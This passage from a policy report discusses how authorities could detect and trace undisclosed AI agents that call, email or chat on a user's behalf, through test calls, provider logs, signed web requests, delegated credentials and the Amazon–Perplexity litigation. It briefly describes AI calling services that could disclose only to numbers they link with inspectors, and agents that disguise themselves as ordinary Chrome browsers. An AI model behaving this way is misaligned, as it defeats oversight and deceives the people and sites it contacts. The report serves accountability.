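If the host is right that an AI called, she still needs to find out whose it was. The number may belong to Maria, to the calling service, or to a wholesaler that rents numbers to calling services. A phone company knows which customer has the number, but it will normally share that only with an authority.

The number shown on a call may also be false. American phone companies attach a digital signature to many calls to vouch for the number, but the signature doesn't show whether a person is speaking. In the fake Biden calls to New Hampshire voters in January 2024, the number shown belonged to a former chair of the state's Democratic party, and the phone company that put the calls on the network had vouched for it.

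The evidence is different in each of the three example contacts:

| Contact | Evidence that there was no notice | Evidence that an AI made the contact | Where the trail may end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking call | The host's memory, unless someone recorded the call | The calling service's recording or log | At a rented or faked number |
| Cold email from the user's mailbox | The email | The agent's log | At Maria, who can say that she wrote it |
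| Refund dispute by web chat | The company's transcript | Typing and mouse behaviour, and the agent's log | At Maria's customer account, for the same reason |

In the email and the refund dispute, the recipient knows who the user is and can't easily prove that she used an AI. On a booking call, the AI may be easier to recognise, but the company behind it is harder to find.

Several parties may then blame each other. The model's maker can say that it supplied only the model, the business that sells the agent can say that Maria told the agent not to disclose that it was an AI, and Maria can say that she didn't know how it opened its calls. Staufer and colleagues describe the same problem on platforms where businesses build their own agents. The platform can't anticipate every use, and the business can't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

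A business's own records may not show which agent sent a message. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave their agents their own identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared access keys, and the rest let them use credentials issued to people. If several agents share a key, the record shows only that one of them sent the message, and if an agent uses an employee's login, the record shows the employee as the sender.

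Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and that someone authorised it, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering every agent to an identified person or company. They are promoting their own registration system, and the gap may be smaller than they suggest, because courts can often hold the business responsible without a registry. In one of their own examples, a Canadian tribunal in 2024 rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. However, the customer in that case already knew that the company was Air Canada. A registry would help the Lyon restaurant only if the agent's call could be traced to an entry in it.

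### Test calls

An authority can avoid most of these difficulties by testing the agent as a user. For example, an inspector could sign up for a booking service and ask its agent to book a table by calling a phone on her own desk. When the phone rings, she already knows that an AI is calling and which company provides it, and she can lawfully record the call because she has arranged for everyone on the line to consent. She then only has to check whether the agent discloses that it is an AI.

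She can also ask the agent whether it is human, pass the phone to a colleague, or tell the agent beforehand not to mention that it is an AI. Test calls suit EU law particularly well because Article 50(1) governs how a system is designed. Repeated calls show how the design works, which a host's complaint about a single call does not.

Test calls are cheap enough to repeat, so they can also catch occasional failures. If an agent leaves out its disclosure in 5% of calls, 20 test calls have a 64% chance of catching at least one failure (1 − 0.95²⁰), and 60 calls have a 95% chance. These figures assume that failures occur at random, so they don't apply if, for example, the agent fails only when it speaks Portuguese and all the test calls are in French.

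A test in which the inspector poses as the recipient works much less well. She could advertise a sofa and wait for messages, but she would again have to guess which ones came from AI agents. Researchers face this problem too, and Wang and colleagues solved it by giving every agent and every student a private page on the test website, so they always knew who was visiting. An inspector could likewise give each agent a separate phone number to call.

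Providers might learn to recognise the inspectors. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, and a calling service could similarly disclose whenever it rings a number it associates with an authority. Inspectors would have to use ordinary accounts and change their numbers. Trade associations and journalists could run the same tests, though they may lack an authority's power to demand documents afterwards.

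An inspector can't sign up for an agent that Maria has built on her own laptop, so this method can't cover people who build their own agents. It also proves little under laws like New Jersey's, which penalise the person who used the bot, because the state has to show what Maria's agent did in a particular conversation.

### Providers' logs

The best evidence of what was said in a particular conversation is usually the provider's own record. Google, for example, says it records the calls it makes for customers, so it could check what a restaurant's host heard. But it has little reason to do so without a complaint or a legal demand, and the host can't check the recording herself.

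These records vary a lot. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of their 30 agents showed the user a detailed trace of their actions and six showed a summary of their reasoning. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only notified users who reached their usage limit. The companies may keep fuller logs than they show, but an authority can't count on those logs existing.

The records may also be split between the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider's systems, according to HaystackID, which sells services for handling electronic evidence. If the agent used a separate calling service, that company has part of the record too. An investigator who gets only Maria's copy might find the instruction "book a table for two" and the report "booked for eight", but not what the agent said in between.

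A rule about logs could require providers to keep the opening words of each contact, any question about whether the caller is human, and the answer, and to delete the rest. China's labelling rules already require providers to keep some records. Keeping whole calls would make breaches easier to prove, but providers would then hold many recordings that capture the voices of the people called and users' private business, including calls to clinics and lawyers.

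### What would a case rest on?

In the United States, proving that an AI made an undisclosed call may not prove a breach, because federal phone law doesn't require the caller to say that it is an AI. A case about an AI voice therefore has to rest on something else, such as missing consent or a false number. The penalties over the fake Biden calls, for example, concerned the caller's number and identity, not the failure to tell voters that the voice was artificial. The FCC fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million for faking the number shown, and the phone company paid $1 million to settle claims that it had failed to verify its caller properly.

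Under California's 2019 bot law, the difficulty is proving intent. A transcript can show that the agent said "I'm human", but an investigator also needs the user's instructions, which are in the user's account, to show what the user wanted. New Jersey's law requires less proof of the user's state of mind, but the state still has to discover the bot. If it catches one undisclosed contact in a thousand, the $2,500 penalty for a first offence averages $2.50 per contact, an amount few users would notice even if they knew about the penalty.

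A company's breaches are easier to find because it uses the same design in every call, so one test can expose thousands of them. A company also has a name, an address and money to lose. These are strong practical reasons to put the duty on providers, as the EU does.

### Fraudsters won't comply

A disclosure rule won't stop someone who phones a grandmother using an AI copy of her grandson's voice, because he won't begin the call by saying that the voice is AI-generated.

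The rule can still make his work harder. If every commercial calling service discloses and users can't switch this off, he has to find or build a tool that doesn't. Anyone can download some capable models, but building a tool with one takes more skill than opening an account. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents they studied relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so these three companies could cut off a large share of the providers that ignored the rule.

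A disclosure rule would also give prosecutors a simpler charge. They would need only the recording and evidence that an AI was speaking, whereas to prove fraud they have to show that the caller knowingly lied to get money. Police can similarly stop a car without number plates before they know whether the driver has stolen it.

Most of the benefit of disclosure comes from people who aren't trying to defraud anyone. Maria uses whatever her booking service provides and has no wish to trick the restaurant. If the service discloses by default, thousands of hosts learn that an AI is calling, and nobody has to catch a user breaking the rule. But people will then hang up on honest users' agents, while the worst callers avoid this by not disclosing. People need other protection against fraudsters, such as calling the grandson back on his usual number.

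### Signed requests and other credentials

Agents can also identify themselves to software. When a browser requests a web page, it sends a short text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the type of browser. An agent can give its own name there, and its provider can publish the agent's internet addresses so that websites can check that name.

At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of 30 agents published stable user-agent strings and IP addresses, which websites can use to identify them. Six explicitly used Chrome-like user-agent strings and connected from home or local addresses, so they looked like ordinary visitors. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

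Signing is meant to fix a weakness of the strings, which anyone can copy. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out a draft standard for it, last updated in September. It works in four steps:

1. The provider creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes that web address.
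3. The website fetches the published key and checks the signature.
4. If they match, the website knows that someone with the secret key for that address signed the request.

The website can then admit, limit or block everything signed for that address. According to the draft, a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless, or whether anyone has authorised the request, and a provider can abandon one address and start again with another. Signing is voluntary, and Meunier and Major say it is for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

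Honest agents may gain little from identifying themselves at present. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that websites mostly refuse agents, through a few intermediaries that apply the same rules for many sites. The study still recommends signed requests, because they would let small operators prove what they are without buying their own range of internet addresses. A website that now blocks all agents because it can't tell them apart could then let some in.

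None of this shows who the user is. A credential that the user delegates to the agent can link the agent to the user's account. For example, Maria could log in to the airline's site and approve a digital pass that lets her agent discuss only one booking. The airline could then check that the pass came from her account. This would suit a refund dispute well, because the airline already knows Maria and mainly needs to know whether the agent has her permission. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the usual standard for such passes handles one step of delegation well but not a chain. If Maria's agent hands the job to a calling service, which hands it to another agent, the airline may be unable to trace the permission back to her.

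The EU is also introducing digital identity wallets, apps that let people store official proof of who they are and share selected facts, such as that they are over 18, without showing everything else. Otsuka and colleagues note that the wallets are for citizens, not agents. Maria could use hers to prove her identity to the airline before she authorises the agent, but the proof wouldn't show who writes the messages that follow.

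Another idea is to let people prove they are human, so that agents don't have to prove anything. A trusted body would check once that Maria is a real person and give her a credential that doesn't contain her name. But she could lend it to her agent. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) makes this point about ordinary accounts, where a valid login proves control of the account and a program can use it as easily as a person can. The paper adds that a simple script can also use an AI agent's credentials, so even a signed claim to be an agent doesn't prove that an AI model is behind it.

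| Credential | What it proves | Who can check it | What it reveals about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser identification string | Nothing by itself, because anyone can copy it | The website | Nothing beyond the use of an agent, if it names one |
| Signed web request | Someone with the key for a particular web address signed the request | The website or the company that filters its traffic | Which agent service the user has chosen |
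| Credential delegated by the user | The user's account authorised certain actions | The service that accepts it | Usually which account the user has |
| EU digital identity wallet | An official fact about a person, such as name or age | Whoever the person shows it to | The facts that the person chooses to show |
| Credential proving that someone is human | A real person obtained it | The service that accepts it | Ideally nothing except that the holder is a person |

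A restaurant host who answers the phone sees none of these credentials. Her phone could in principle display "AI agent, calling for a customer of this service", but only if phone companies carried the signal and handsets showed it. Email would be easier, because mail programs already check signatures from the sender's domain and could display a label next to the sender's name. Credentials can help an authority trace an agent, but recipients won't learn anything from them until software displays them in words.

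### Amazon and Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf and for refusing to stop when asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). According to Mondaq, Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising.

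On 9 March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems after finding strong evidence that the company had broken federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order within days and threw it out on 4 August.

The court's reasoning depended on how Comet, Perplexity's browser, works. Comet runs on the user's own computer, and its assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The court therefore held that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help. However advanced the assistant is, the judges wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy,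 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals.

The court ruled only on the meaning of "access" in the two hacking laws, not on whether an agent has to identify itself. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) stresses that contract and tort claims remain open. It also advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents visit. That advice could favor agents that are harder to identify. ChatGPT Agent, the only agent in the index that signed its requests, browses from a computer that OpenAI hosts, so it may have less protection under this ruling than an agent that runs on the user's laptop and looks like any other browser.

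Treating the user as the one who accesses the site also moves some of the risk to her. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. In comments on McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He sees a problem with either answer, because people can't check the terms of every site they visit, but Amazon had made very clear that it didn't want these agents.

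The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the latest reported step in the case. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers, and that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

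Amazon began blocking Meta's agent Muse, saying that it doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. Users who sent Muse to shop on Amazon got a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon argues that services that buy things for customers should operate openly and accept a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants.

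Perplexity has defended its agents' access to websites by saying that they "work just like a human assistant", according to Staufer and colleagues. A secretary who orders printer paper from her employer's Amazon account doesn't announce herself either. The comparison is fairly good on the question of deception, because nobody at Amazon mistakes Perplexity's Comet for a person. EU law makes a similar distinction, since Article 50(1) protects people and not web servers. Amazon's better argument is that it should be able to decide which software it deals with, and it can't do that if agents look like ordinary browsers. But Amazon also wants to show customers advertisements, which is a reason for some scepticism about how it would use that power.

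Amazon evidently found a way to recognise Muse without relying on it to identify itself. Muse also makes phone calls, and a restaurant that would rather not take them has to rely on the host to recognise them by listening.
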